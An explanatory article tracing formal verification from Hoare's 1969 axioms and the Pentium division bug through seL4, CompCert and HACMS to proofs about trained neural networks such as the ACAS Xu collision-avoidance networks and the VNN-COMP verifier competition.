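# Formal verification of learned AI components when safety cannot be fully specified

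## Formal proof in hardware and software, 1969–2017

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a written requirement. A proof covers every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Chip makers took the method up in the 1990s, mainly for arithmetic, and researchers later extended it to an operating-system kernel, a compiler and a few networked services. Since about 2010, researchers have also tried to apply it to learned components, which are parts of a system, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from a programmer's instructions. The main obstacle is that a proof needs an exact statement of correct behaviour, which exists for arithmetic but not for most of the tasks people train networks to do.

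Every such proof concerns a system (a circuit, a program or a trained network) and its environment (everything that supplies the system's inputs and receives its outputs). The specification is a mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do, usually under stated assumptions about the environment. A proof is a chain of logical steps from those assumptions and a description of the system to the specification.

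Verification shows that a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification is what people wanted. For example, a lift controller's specification might require only that the car never move while the doors are open. A controller that never moves the car meets this specification, and a correct proof could show that it does. Only someone who knows what lifts are for would notice that the specification is missing a requirement.

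### Hoare's preconditions and postconditions

The idea of reasoning about programs as if they were theorems is nearly as old as the computer. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces it through Alan Turing's 1949 paper on checking a large routine, Robert Floyd's 1967 paper and Tony Hoare's 1969 paper. Forty years later, Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, recalled that he had hoped for axioms of programming like Euclid's for land measurement. They had to be strong enough for programmers to show that their programs were correct, but weak enough to suit the wide variety of computers then in use.

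The 1969 paper, Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation P {Q} R. Here Q is a program, P is the precondition (what one assumes before it starts) and R is the postcondition (what must be true when it finishes). Computer scientists now call the whole expression a Hoare triple. Hoare's worked example happens to be division, by the slow method of repeated subtraction:

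    r := x;  q := 0;
    while y ≤ r do (r := r − y;  q := 1 + q)

The program divides x by y and leaves the quotient in q and the remainder in r. All four numbers are non-negative integers. Hoare set no precondition. His postcondition was that x = r + y × q and that the remainder is smaller than the divisor.

Hoare's formal proof of this takes twelve lines and uses one axiom and a few rules. The axiom covers assignment. For a statement to be true of r after the machine sets r to some expression, the same statement must have been true of that expression beforehand. A rule of composition joins two pieces of program when the postcondition of one is the precondition of the next. The loop requires an assertion that every pass leaves true, which programmers now call an invariant. Here the invariant is x = r + y × q. It is true at the start, when r equals x and q is 0. Each pass subtracts y from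 r and adds 1 to q, and since (r − y) + y × (1 + q) equals r + y × q, the invariant stays true. The loop ends only when y ≤ r is false, and this fact and the invariant together form the postcondition.

The example's specification is also incomplete, even though the program is only two lines long and has an obvious purpose. If y is zero, y ≤ r is always true, so the program subtracts zero forever. The triple still holds because it concerns only what is true if the program finishes. Hoare described the property he had proved as necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and he left termination to a separate argument.

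Hoare also acknowledged that a proof depends on the machine that runs the program. Computers hold integers of limited size, and machines differ in what they do when a sum grows too large: one may stop, another may return the largest number it can hold, and a third may wrap round to zero. Each behaviour corresponds to a different axiom, and a proof that uses one axiom does not hold on a machine that satisfies another. The compiler and the circuits must also be correct. A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean, including the specification, the assumptions, the model of the system and the software that checks the proof. On the specification, Hoare held that what matters most about a program is whether it does what its user wants, and he offered his method for cases where somebody can describe those wishes rigorously.

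### Model checking and theorem proving

Neither hand proofs nor exhaustive testing scales to real machines. Harrison (2006), in *Formal verification of floating-point arithmetic at Intel*, counted 2^160 possible pairs of inputs to a single adder. At a billion pairs a second, testing them all would take more than 10^31 years. He also estimated that Intel's designers introduced about 8,000 bugs while designing the Pentium 4, though the company caught nearly all of them before making any chips. Two families of tools emerged to check designs more thoroughly than sampling can.

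Model checking, which dates from the early 1980s, treats the system as a machine with finitely many states. A program checks every reachable state for violations of the specification. It needs little human help, and when it finds a violation, it can print the steps that led there. Large systems are difficult to check because each additional bit of memory can double the number of states. Intel used model checking for bus protocols, the rules by which parts of a computer take turns on a shared connection.

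In theorem proving, a person builds a proof using software called a theorem prover, and a trusted program checks each step. This takes far more labour, but the proof can cover real numbers, limits and infinite sets because it doesn't rely on enumeration. Harrison argued that finite-state methods help little with serious arithmetic. Even specifying a sine function's correct output in terms of individual bits is hard.

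Model checkers and theorem provers both have to be sound, which means that whatever they report as proved is true. A tool is complete if it can prove every true statement, given enough time. A model checker for finite systems can be both sound and complete if it has enough memory. A theorem prover for general mathematics cannot be complete, because Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of rules proves every truth of arithmetic. Its users therefore accept that it may fail to find a proof, but they require that it never accept an invalid one. HOL Light, the prover that Harrison used at Intel, ensures soundness by allowing only a small core to create theorems, through very simple steps of inference. All the automation has to go through that core, so a mistake in the automation can waste a user's time but cannot produce a false theorem.

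### The Pentium division fault

Intel had a particular reason to spend money on this. The Pentium, released in 1993, divided twice as fast as the chip before it because it produced two bits of the quotient at each step instead of one. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, explains the method, which amounts to long division in base 4. At each step the chip chooses a quotient digit from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, subtracts that multiple of the divisor d from the partial remainder p, and multiplies the result by 4. A negative digit can make up for an earlier digit that was slightly too big, so the choice need only be roughly right, and the chip can look it up in a table using the leading bits of p and d.

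The ratio p/d must stay between −8/3 and 8/3 at the start of each step, which is an invariant in Hoare's sense. A digit is "roughly right" if subtracting it brings the ratio to between −2/3 and 2/3, because multiplying by 4 then restores the original range for the next step. If p/d is close to 8/3 and the table supplies a 0 instead of a 2, the subtraction changes nothing, the multiplication carries the ratio above 10, and no later digit can correct the error.

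The division table had 2,048 cells, and in the first Pentiums five cells that should have held a 2 held a 0. Intel said a script had dropped a few entries while transferring the table to the chip. Shirriff examined the chip's transistors under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, all along one edge of the region of 2s; 11 were harmless. He concluded that the designers had set that boundary incorrectly. The chip's fast adder can make a lookup land one cell below the proper one, so they had to adjust the boundaries of the regions, but they lowered one that should have stayed where it was. Robert Colwell, the architect of a later Intel chip, said engineers had shrunk the table because of a faulty proof, which the testers trusted. Shirriff rejects this account because in it the table came from the earlier 486 chip, which had no such table.

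Chance would rarely have led anyone to the bad cells, because only about one random division in 9 billion reaches them. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, gives a proof that a divisor is at risk only if it has six consecutive ones in positions 5 to 10 of its binary form. The best-known failing case came from an engineer, Tim Coe:

    4195835 / 3145727 = 1.333820449136…   (correct)
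    4195835 / 3145727 = 1.333739068902…   (flawed Pentium)

Multiply the Pentium's quotient by the divisor, subtract the result from 4195835, and the chip gives 256 instead of 0.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician who was adding up reciprocals of prime numbers, brought the fault to light. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) describes how he spent months in 1994 ruling out other causes. He suspected his own program of about 3,000 lines, then his compiler (which did have a bug), then the computer's internal connections. He also tested a display model in an office-supply shop before concluding that the processor was at fault. Intel's engineers had already found the flaw in their own tests that spring or summer and had prepared a corrected chip. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed them. After weeks of bad press, and after IBM stopped shipping Pentium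 machines, Intel offered to replace every flawed chip, and in January 1995 it announced a charge of $475 million.

### Division proved at AMD and Intel

AMD was then finishing the K5, its first competitor to the Pentium. The K5 divides by a short program of built-in instructions, or microcode, and Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1998), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program*, proved that program correct with the theorem prover ACL2. Their main theorem is one line long. Let p and d be floating-point numbers (numbers in binary scientific notation) with at most 64 significant bits and an exponent in the usual range, let d not be zero, and let mode be any of the permitted ways of rounding. Then

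    divide(p, d, mode) = round(p/d, mode)

The left side is the result of 32 lines of microcode, and the right side is the exact quotient, rounded once.

The microcode starts with a table of 128 reciprocals accurate to about eight bits. Two rounds of Newton's method, a technique for improving an approximation, bring the relative error below 2^−28. The program then multiplies this reciprocal by the dividend to get the first piece of the quotient, computes the exact remainder, and repeats until it has four pieces of up to 24 bits each. Finally, it adds the pieces, smallest first, with rounding that records in the last bit whether anything was lost.

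In the first half of the proof, Moore and his co-authors assumed that the registers could hold numbers of any size. They showed that each piece of the quotient is at least 23 binary places smaller than the piece before it, so the pieces barely overlap, and that the special rounding of the intermediate sums cannot change the final answer. In the second half, they showed that every intermediate value fits the register meant for it, which justified the assumption. The proof relied on hundreds of small lemmas about rounding. On a web page titled *AMD5k86 Floating-Point Division*, Moore recalled that the team first had to formalise and prove much "floating-point folklore", facts that every designer knew but nobody had written down as theorems.

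ACL2 had to establish that all 128 entries in the reciprocal table were accurate enough. The team defined the required accuracy as a property that ACL2 could compute, and ACL2 checked the whole table in about a hundredth of a second. A similar check of the Pentium's table, against proven boundaries, would have exposed the five zeros. Other researchers soon verified dividers of the Pentium's type, some with automatic methods and some with theorem provers.

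Moore and colleagues reported that their theorem leaves out infinities, signed zeros and the codes for "not a number", which AMD covered by exhaustive testing, and that it assumes the adder and the multiplier work. Both the microcode and the specification use the function round, which the team did not prove agrees with the published standard for floating-point arithmetic. They wrote that after a mechanical proof, a bug could still lie in a mismatch between the hardware and its description, in a property missing from the theorem, in the prover, or in a goal that was not what anybody needed. They had revised the proof script several times, always because their description of some hardware unit did not match the unit.

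AMD continued to use the method. In *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the AMD K5*, Russinoff proved the chip's square-root instruction correct, and his analysis led to a change in the microcode. His *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the Floating Point Multiplication* covered a later processor, the K7, at a lower level. He described the circuits that multiply, divide and take square roots as logical operations on bit strings, and proved that they satisfy requirements stated in ordinary arithmetic.

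Intel's Itanium processors have no division instruction. The chip supplies a rough reciprocal, and short sequences of ordinary instructions refine it and compute the quotient. Harrison's *Formal verification of IA-64 division algorithms* (2000) covers the sequences that Intel recommended to programmers. If y approximates 1/b with relative error ε, so that y = (1/b)(1 + ε), the software computes e = 1 − by, which equals −ε, and then y + ey, which equals (1/b)(1 − ε²). Each round squares the error and so roughly doubles the number of correct bits.

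Approximating a quotient closely is easy, but rounding it correctly is much harder. The software computes a value q* very near the true quotient a/b, then rounds it to the nearest floating-point number. If the halfway point between two neighbouring floating-point numbers lies between q* and a/b, they round in opposite directions and the answer is wrong in its final digit. Harrison proved in HOL Light that this cannot happen if q* is closer to a/b than a/b is to any halfway point. He also proved that, for numbers with p significant bits, a/b differs from any floating-point number or halfway point it does not equal by at least |a/b| / 2^(2p+2). Any algorithm whose error is smaller than that must round correctly. Some of Intel's algorithms meet this bound because they can use higher precision in intermediate steps. For those that cannot, Harrison needed sharper theorems.

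The proofs also helped the engineers make some algorithms faster by showing which safety margins were unnecessary. Harrison's results still depend on the hardware's multiply-and-add instruction, which he assumed to be correct. He told an audience in 2006 that proving his assumptions was someone else's job.

### Why the divider has a usable specification

The right-hand side of AMD's theorem, round(p/d, mode), is short, and a reader can quickly judge whether it describes what a divider should do, so validating it takes almost no effort. These properties are easy to overlook because they come automatically in arithmetic.

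The specification is also total, meaning that it defines exactly one correct answer, down to the last bit, for every pair of operands in its range and every rounding mode. It does not depend on how the machine works, so the same expression applies to the Pentium, the K5 and the Itanium, which divide in three different ways.

In 1985 the industry agreed on a standard, IEEE 754, which defines the result of a division as the exact quotient, rounded. Because of this standard, no one in the dispute over the Pentium argued that 1.333739 was an acceptable value for 4195835/3145727. They argued about how often the error would occur and whether it mattered. Intel calculated that a typical user would meet the fault once in 27,000 years, while IBM estimated once every few days. Nicely's view was closer to Intel's.

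### A kernel, a compiler and a helicopter

Software rarely has specifications that tidy, but in the 2000s two projects showed that full proofs were possible for practical programs. The first verified seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that allocates memory and processor time and keeps programs apart. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) used the theorem prover Isabelle to prove that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C behave exactly as an abstract description of it prescribes. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or performs an unsafe memory access. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years, including building tools, while designing and writing the kernel had taken little more than two. The team found 144 bugs in the C code during the verification.

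The abstract description is nearly 5,000 lines long, so validating it is much more work than reading round(p/d, mode). In 2009 the proof also assumed the correctness of the compiler, the start-up code, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler by proving a correspondence between the C and the machine code.

A compiler bug can turn a correct program into an incorrect one, so a proof about the source code may not hold for the machine code. CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, addresses this weakness. Xavier Leroy proved in the theorem prover Coq, since renamed Rocq, that the machine code CompCert produces behaves as the source program permits, as long as the source does nothing that the language leaves undefined. His 2009 paper, *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, reports that the work took about three person-years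 and 42,000 lines of Coq, roughly three quarters of them proof. The specification is again clear in outline, since the output must mean the same as the input, but it depends on a formal definition of what C programs mean, which people had to write and could get wrong.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested the result unusually directly in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They generated random C programs, compared how different compilers handled them, and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. After about six years of processor time, they had found no case of wrong code in the proved parts of CompCert. The errors they did find in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover.

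DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested whether such guarantees would hold against an intelligent opponent. Its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, 2012–2017) rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot, and hired professional attackers to try to break in. On the helicopter, seL4 separated the critical functions from an ordinary, unverified Linux system. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that the attackers began with complete control of the Linux side and still could not break out of it or interfere with the flight. The engineers had proved correct only a few components that everything else depended on, which was enough to stop the attacks that this team tried. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a programme document of the British research agency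 ARIA, Ammann cites HACMS as evidence in principle that verified components can secure a larger system.

### Bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. All three had machine-checked proofs. By reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs that the proofs had missed, some serious enough to crash servers or return wrong results to clients.

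None of the 16 bugs found were in the protocols that the proofs covered, which is strong evidence that the proofs were effective. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects a proved program to files, the network and the operating system. The proofs relied on assumptions about this layer that were false. For instance, code for restoring a server after a crash could fail on a half-written log. Three more bugs were in the specifications, which allowed behaviour that the designers did not want. The other two were in the verification tools, where a fault could lead a user to believe wrongly that a proof had succeeded.

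These are much the same places that Moore and colleagues had listed for the K5 nearly twenty years earlier. A proof removes errors from the parts of a system it covers, so the remaining errors are concentrated in the trusted base, where people have to look for them by other means. A growing share of the human work belongs there, now that language models can write many of the proofs. Ammann makes this point about large-scale verification in general, arguing that people need to audit the specifications and the assumptions around them because trust comes to rest on these.

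Sixteen bugs in three research systems is a small sample, and the three specification errors were the kind people can fix. Once someone points out that a database must not lose a client's request, an expert can add that requirement to the specification and redo the proof.

### A stop-sign detector

As a mathematical object, a neural network that detects stop signs in a car's camera images looks no harder to verify than a divider. Its input is a finite grid of numbers, its output is yes or no, and it computes the output through a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and comparisons. A theorem prover that can handle floating-point arithmetic can represent each of these operations.

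AMD's theorem states that the divider's output equals round(p/d, mode). A similar theorem for the detector would have to state that, for every image x, detector(x) is "yes" exactly when x shows a stop sign, and no one has a formula for that condition in terms of pixel values. A rule about red octagons with four white letters would reject a sign half covered in snow, or one seen at an angle at dusk, and would accept a photograph of a stop sign on the side of a bus. Each repair to the rule brings up further cases, and careful people will disagree about some of them, such as a sign that a road crew has taken down and left leaning against a fence, still facing the traffic. Engineers train the network on labelled photographs because they cannot write the rule that the theorem would need.

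## Proofs about trained networks, from 2010

Even when nobody can define a network's whole task, people can often state one thing its output must or must not do, and a proof can cover that. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early method for such proofs, which Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published in 2010. The networks applied a smooth S-shaped function at each node. Pulina and Tacchella replaced each curve with straight segments and passed the result to an SMT solver, a general-purpose program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. When the solver found a violation that existed only in the approximation, they made the approximation finer and tried again. The method could handle at most 20 hidden nodes, which are those between a network's inputs and outputs.

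Today's tools can handle some networks with millions of parameters. They still start with a conservative approximation and refine it when it is too coarse.

### ReLU networks

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. Each hidden node computes s, a sum of the previous layer's values multiplied by fixed weights, plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(s) = max(0, s). The node is active if s is positive, in which case it passes s on unchanged, and inactive if s is negative, in which case it outputs 0. Once we know which nodes are active, the output is a linear function of the input, so the whole network consists of linear pieces joined together.

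Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two small networks with the same layout. The first computes the larger of its two inputs exactly, as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). The second has less tidy weights, of the kind that training produces:

    h1 = ReLU(0.33·x1 + 0.2·x2)
    h2 = ReLU(−0.1·x1 + 1.13·x2)
    h3 = ReLU(1.03·x1 − 1.03·x2)
    y  = 0.24·h1 + 0.84·h2 + 0.97·h3 + 0.07

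It is harder to see what this one computes. For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), Bollig gives outputs of 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, so the network seems to approximate the maximum too. At (10, 0), however, the output is 10.853, an error that testing only the first three inputs would have missed. The sum at h2 is negative for this input, so h2 switches off and no longer offsets the contribution from h1.

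A network verifier is a program that settles such questions for all the inputs in a set. The user supplies a precondition P on the inputs (say, that both lie between 0 and 10) and a postcondition Q on the output (say, that y is within 0.5 of the larger input). The verifier then searches for a counterexample:

    an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(N(x)) is false

Here N(x) is the network's output. If the verifier finds such an input, the property is false and the user has a failing case to study, such as (10, 0) in this example. If it proves that no such input exists, the property is true. P and Q usually consist of linear inequalities, so the ReLUs are the only non-linear part of the problem.

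### Bounding and splitting

A smaller network shows how verifiers reason. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is y ≤ 1:

    h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
    h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
    y  = h1 + h2

This network computes the distance between its inputs, so the property is true. The method of trying to prove it that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which calculates a range for each value in the network from the ranges of its inputs. Since x1 and x2 lie in [0, 1], x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 both lie in [−1, 1]. The ReLU turns [−1, 1] into [0, 1], so h1 and h2 both lie in [0, 1], and y lies in [0, 2]. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. An output of 2 would require x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 both to equal 1, which is impossible, but interval arithmetic ignores the relation between h1 and h2.

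A linear relaxation keeps track of how the nodes depend on the inputs. Suppose a ReLU's sum s can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, gives the standard way to replace the ReLU's bent line with the triangle around it:

    h ≥ 0,   h ≥ s,   h ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

In the example, let s = x1 − x2, so l = −1 and u = 1. The third inequality gives h1 ≤ (s + 1)/2. The sum at the second node is −s, so h2 ≤ (1 − s)/2. Adding the two gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property.

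Relaxation can fail to prove a true property because the triangle includes points that are not on the ReLU's graph. Suppose the output is h1 − h2 and the property is that it never exceeds x1 − x2. The property holds because the two expressions are always equal. But when x1 = x2, the relaxation allows h1 = 1/2 and h2 = 0, so the verifier cannot rule out an output of 1/2.

Splitting the problem into cases solves this. If x1 ≥ x2, the first node is active and the second inactive, so h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = 0. If x1 ≤ x2, then h1 = 0 and h2 = x2 − x1. Each case contains only linear expressions. In the original network, y equals x1 − x2 in the first case and x2 − x1 in the second, and neither can exceed 1. In the altered network, h1 − h2 equals x1 − x2 in both cases, so splitting proves the property that relaxation could not prove.

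A verifier that uses only bounds is sound but not complete, so it must sometimes return "unknown". Splitting on every ReLU makes the method complete in theory, but it creates up to 2^n cases for n ReLUs, or about 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. Practical verifiers therefore alternate bounding and splitting, a strategy called branch and bound. They compute bounds first and stop if these prove the property. Otherwise they split on one ReLU, or halve an input's range, and compute new bounds for each part. The new bounds are tighter and often show that other ReLUs are always active or always inactive in that part, so those need no splitting.

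### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues at Stanford built Reluplex to prove properties of a neural-network prototype of ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a new collision-avoidance system. ACAS Xu takes in the position and speed of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and either reports that its own aircraft is clear of conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They tried replacing the table with an array of 45 neural networks, which together took up less than 3 megabytes.

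Each of the 45 networks has five inputs, six hidden layers with a total of 300 ReLUs, and five outputs. The inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each output is a score for one of the five pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The system has one network for each combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values).

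Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear inequalities. Simplex starts from a trial assignment of values that may break some of the inequalities and repairs it step by step. Reluplex represents each ReLU with two variables, one for the incoming sum and one for the output, and allows their values to violate the ReLU relation temporarily. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two hidden nodes and always outputs its input. They look for an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5. All values start at 0. Reluplex raises the network's output to 0.5, which requires an output of 0.5 from the first hidden node. That node's incoming sum is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 too, then sets the network's input to 0.5 to match. The second node's sum becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0, as a ReLU requires. All the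 conditions now hold, so Reluplex has found an answer without splitting any ReLU into separate cases.

When repairs fail, Reluplex has to split on a ReLU. The team's program did this only after five attempts to repair the ReLU, and once it had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined the rest. The team tested solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours for each question. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each. Of the four general SMT solvers tested, two solved none and two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three.

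The team then wrote ten properties that the collision-avoidance networks ought to have. The third concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

    Precondition
      distance to the intruder:    1,500 to 1,800 feet
      direction of the intruder:   within 0.06 radians of straight ahead
      intruder's relative heading: at least 3.10 radians (nearly opposite)
      own speed:                   at least 980 feet per second
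      intruder's speed:            at least 960 feet per second
    Postcondition
      "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

Reluplex proved this for 42 networks in just under eight hours. The team left out the three networks that handle cases where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would stay vertically separated for at least another minute.

The proof covers every combination of values in these ranges, but the property is weak. At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so if they are at the same height, they are less than a second from colliding. A network that gave its first warning at that moment would satisfy the property, but the warning would come too late to be useful. Any advised turn would also satisfy the property, even one in the wrong direction.

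The results for all ten properties were mixed:

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours for finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
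| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than own aircraft: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11.1 |
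| 9. Intruder nearby, previously "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the team planned to remove it by retraining. Property 2 was false for 35 of the 36 networks, because they tend to repeat whatever advice they gave last, but the team investigated and decided that this behaviour was acceptable. People had to determine that the specification was at fault, because the verifier could only show that the networks violated it.

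### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such a property is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. Here, a proposed solution is an input that might violate the property, and checking it means running the network once. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it. No one knows a fast method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

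The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "b is false" with 1 − b. For a clause whose alternatives have the values q1, q2 and q3, the network computes

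    1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its alternatives is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses. The total can equal n if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction needs an extra part that restricts them to exactly 0 or 1. The paper's formula for this does not work, because it equals 0 at x = 1/2 and so allows that value too. The theorem still holds, because the formula can be replaced by requiring x − 2·ReLU(x − 1/2) to equal 0, which on the interval from 0 to 1 happens only at the two ends.

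NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a method may still be fast on most of the networks people build. Verification is harder for ordinary programs with unlimited loops and memory, because no algorithm can decide every such question about them.

### Where the ACAS Xu properties came from

Engineers could write the properties because the networks' inputs are physical quantities. "An intruder straight ahead and approaching" corresponds to ranges of distances, angles and speeds, which an engineer can write down in five lines. Nobody can write a similar definition of a stop sign in terms of the pixel values that a detector takes in.

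The ACAS Xu networks could also be compared against a reference, the lookup table they were meant to reproduce in less space. The designers had produced the table by optimisation, using a mathematical model of how encounters unfold, to make collisions less likely without raising too many unnecessary alerts. When a network disagreed with the table, the team therefore had grounds for calling the disagreement an error.

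The table is still not a complete specification. It lists advice at separate points, while a network also gives advice for everything in between, and Katz and colleagues report that this sometimes makes the networks better than the table. A theorem that required exact agreement would rule out those improvements. Neither agreement with the table nor the ten properties would show that aircraft following the advice stay apart, because that also depends on how the aircraft move over time. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work that would combine their method with an earlier analysis of an ACAS X controller in table form.

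### Larger networks and faster solvers

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for verifiers. Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools each year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers allowed 116 seconds to check each combination of network and property from the Reluplex study. In 2017, some of these checks took days and others did not finish.

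α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, won in 2026. It passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer, which graphics processors can do for many cases at once. The Greek letters stand for two improvements. The triangle around a ReLU has more than one valid lower edge, since h ≥ α·s is true for any slope α from 0 to 1, and the program adjusts the slopes to get the tightest final bound. The β values add each splitting decision, such as "this ReLU is active", to the bound calculation. For smaller networks, the program can also pass the problem to a conventional optimiser.

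The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks ranged from 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the problems, or about 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits. It settled 1,551 problems but proved only 544 properties, so most of the proofs required more than bounding.

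The 94% figure covers problems that researchers chose with verifiers in mind. Almost a third of them involve sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The network with 138 million parameters is used in 18 problems, and in some of these only one pixel of the image may vary. Two networks are vision transformers, which are related to the networks behind language models. Their designers shrank them to fewer than 80,000 parameters to make verification feasible, and these networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Many of the problems concern local robustness, meaning that a network's decision stays the same for all inputs within a set distance of a given one.

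Researchers can easily find harder problems. One who proposed a set of test problems ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers, which he had trained specifically to be verifiable, and 2,994 runs did not finish within 1,000 seconds. For one task, widening the network increased the number of unfinished runs from 658 to 1,433 out of 10,000.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Each correct answer in the competition earned 10 points and each incorrect one lost 150. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer, counting claimed violations without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Agate had 955, and its author traced many of its problems to a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples.

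These counts probably miss some false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof gets full marks unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Two sets of problems address this weakness. One contains counterexamples that its creators planted where the usual search methods have trouble finding them. The other consists of logic puzzles with known answers, which its creator turned into networks much as Katz and colleagues had done.

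The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, shows why users might want stronger evidence than a good competition record. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is one of the competition's organisers, created it in two months with an AI programming assistant, Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers. That is an impressive test result, but anyone who relies on one of Vibecheck's proofs still has to trust a large program that an AI system wrote.

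### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Verifiers usually prove theorems about networks that compute with real numbers. The networks in use compute with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so these theorems leave out rounding. Hoare warned about this kind of mismatch in 1969, and AMD's theorem avoided it by specifying the rounded result.

Rounding can enter in two places. The first is the verifier's own calculation. Reluplex used floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 steps, the program measured the accumulated error and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness.

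In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard exploited floating-point errors to construct images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had reported that no such images existed. They also showed that an attacker who can alter a network's structure or weights can make CROWN, the bounding method on which α,β-CROWN builds, return wrong results.

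The machine that runs the network also rounds, and a better verifier does not remove that rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier can correctly bound the output of the network computed in exact real arithmetic (theoretical soundness) without correctly bounding the output of the deployed network (practical soundness). The problem arises even when adding a list of constants, which every network has to do in some form.

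Precision is one reason. In single precision, where numbers have about seven decimal digits, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding. In double precision the answer is 1. The order of addition also matters. A double-precision machine that rounds down gets 0 if it computes 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts before adding the 1. Graphics processors divide long sums among many units that may finish in any order, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input on different runs.

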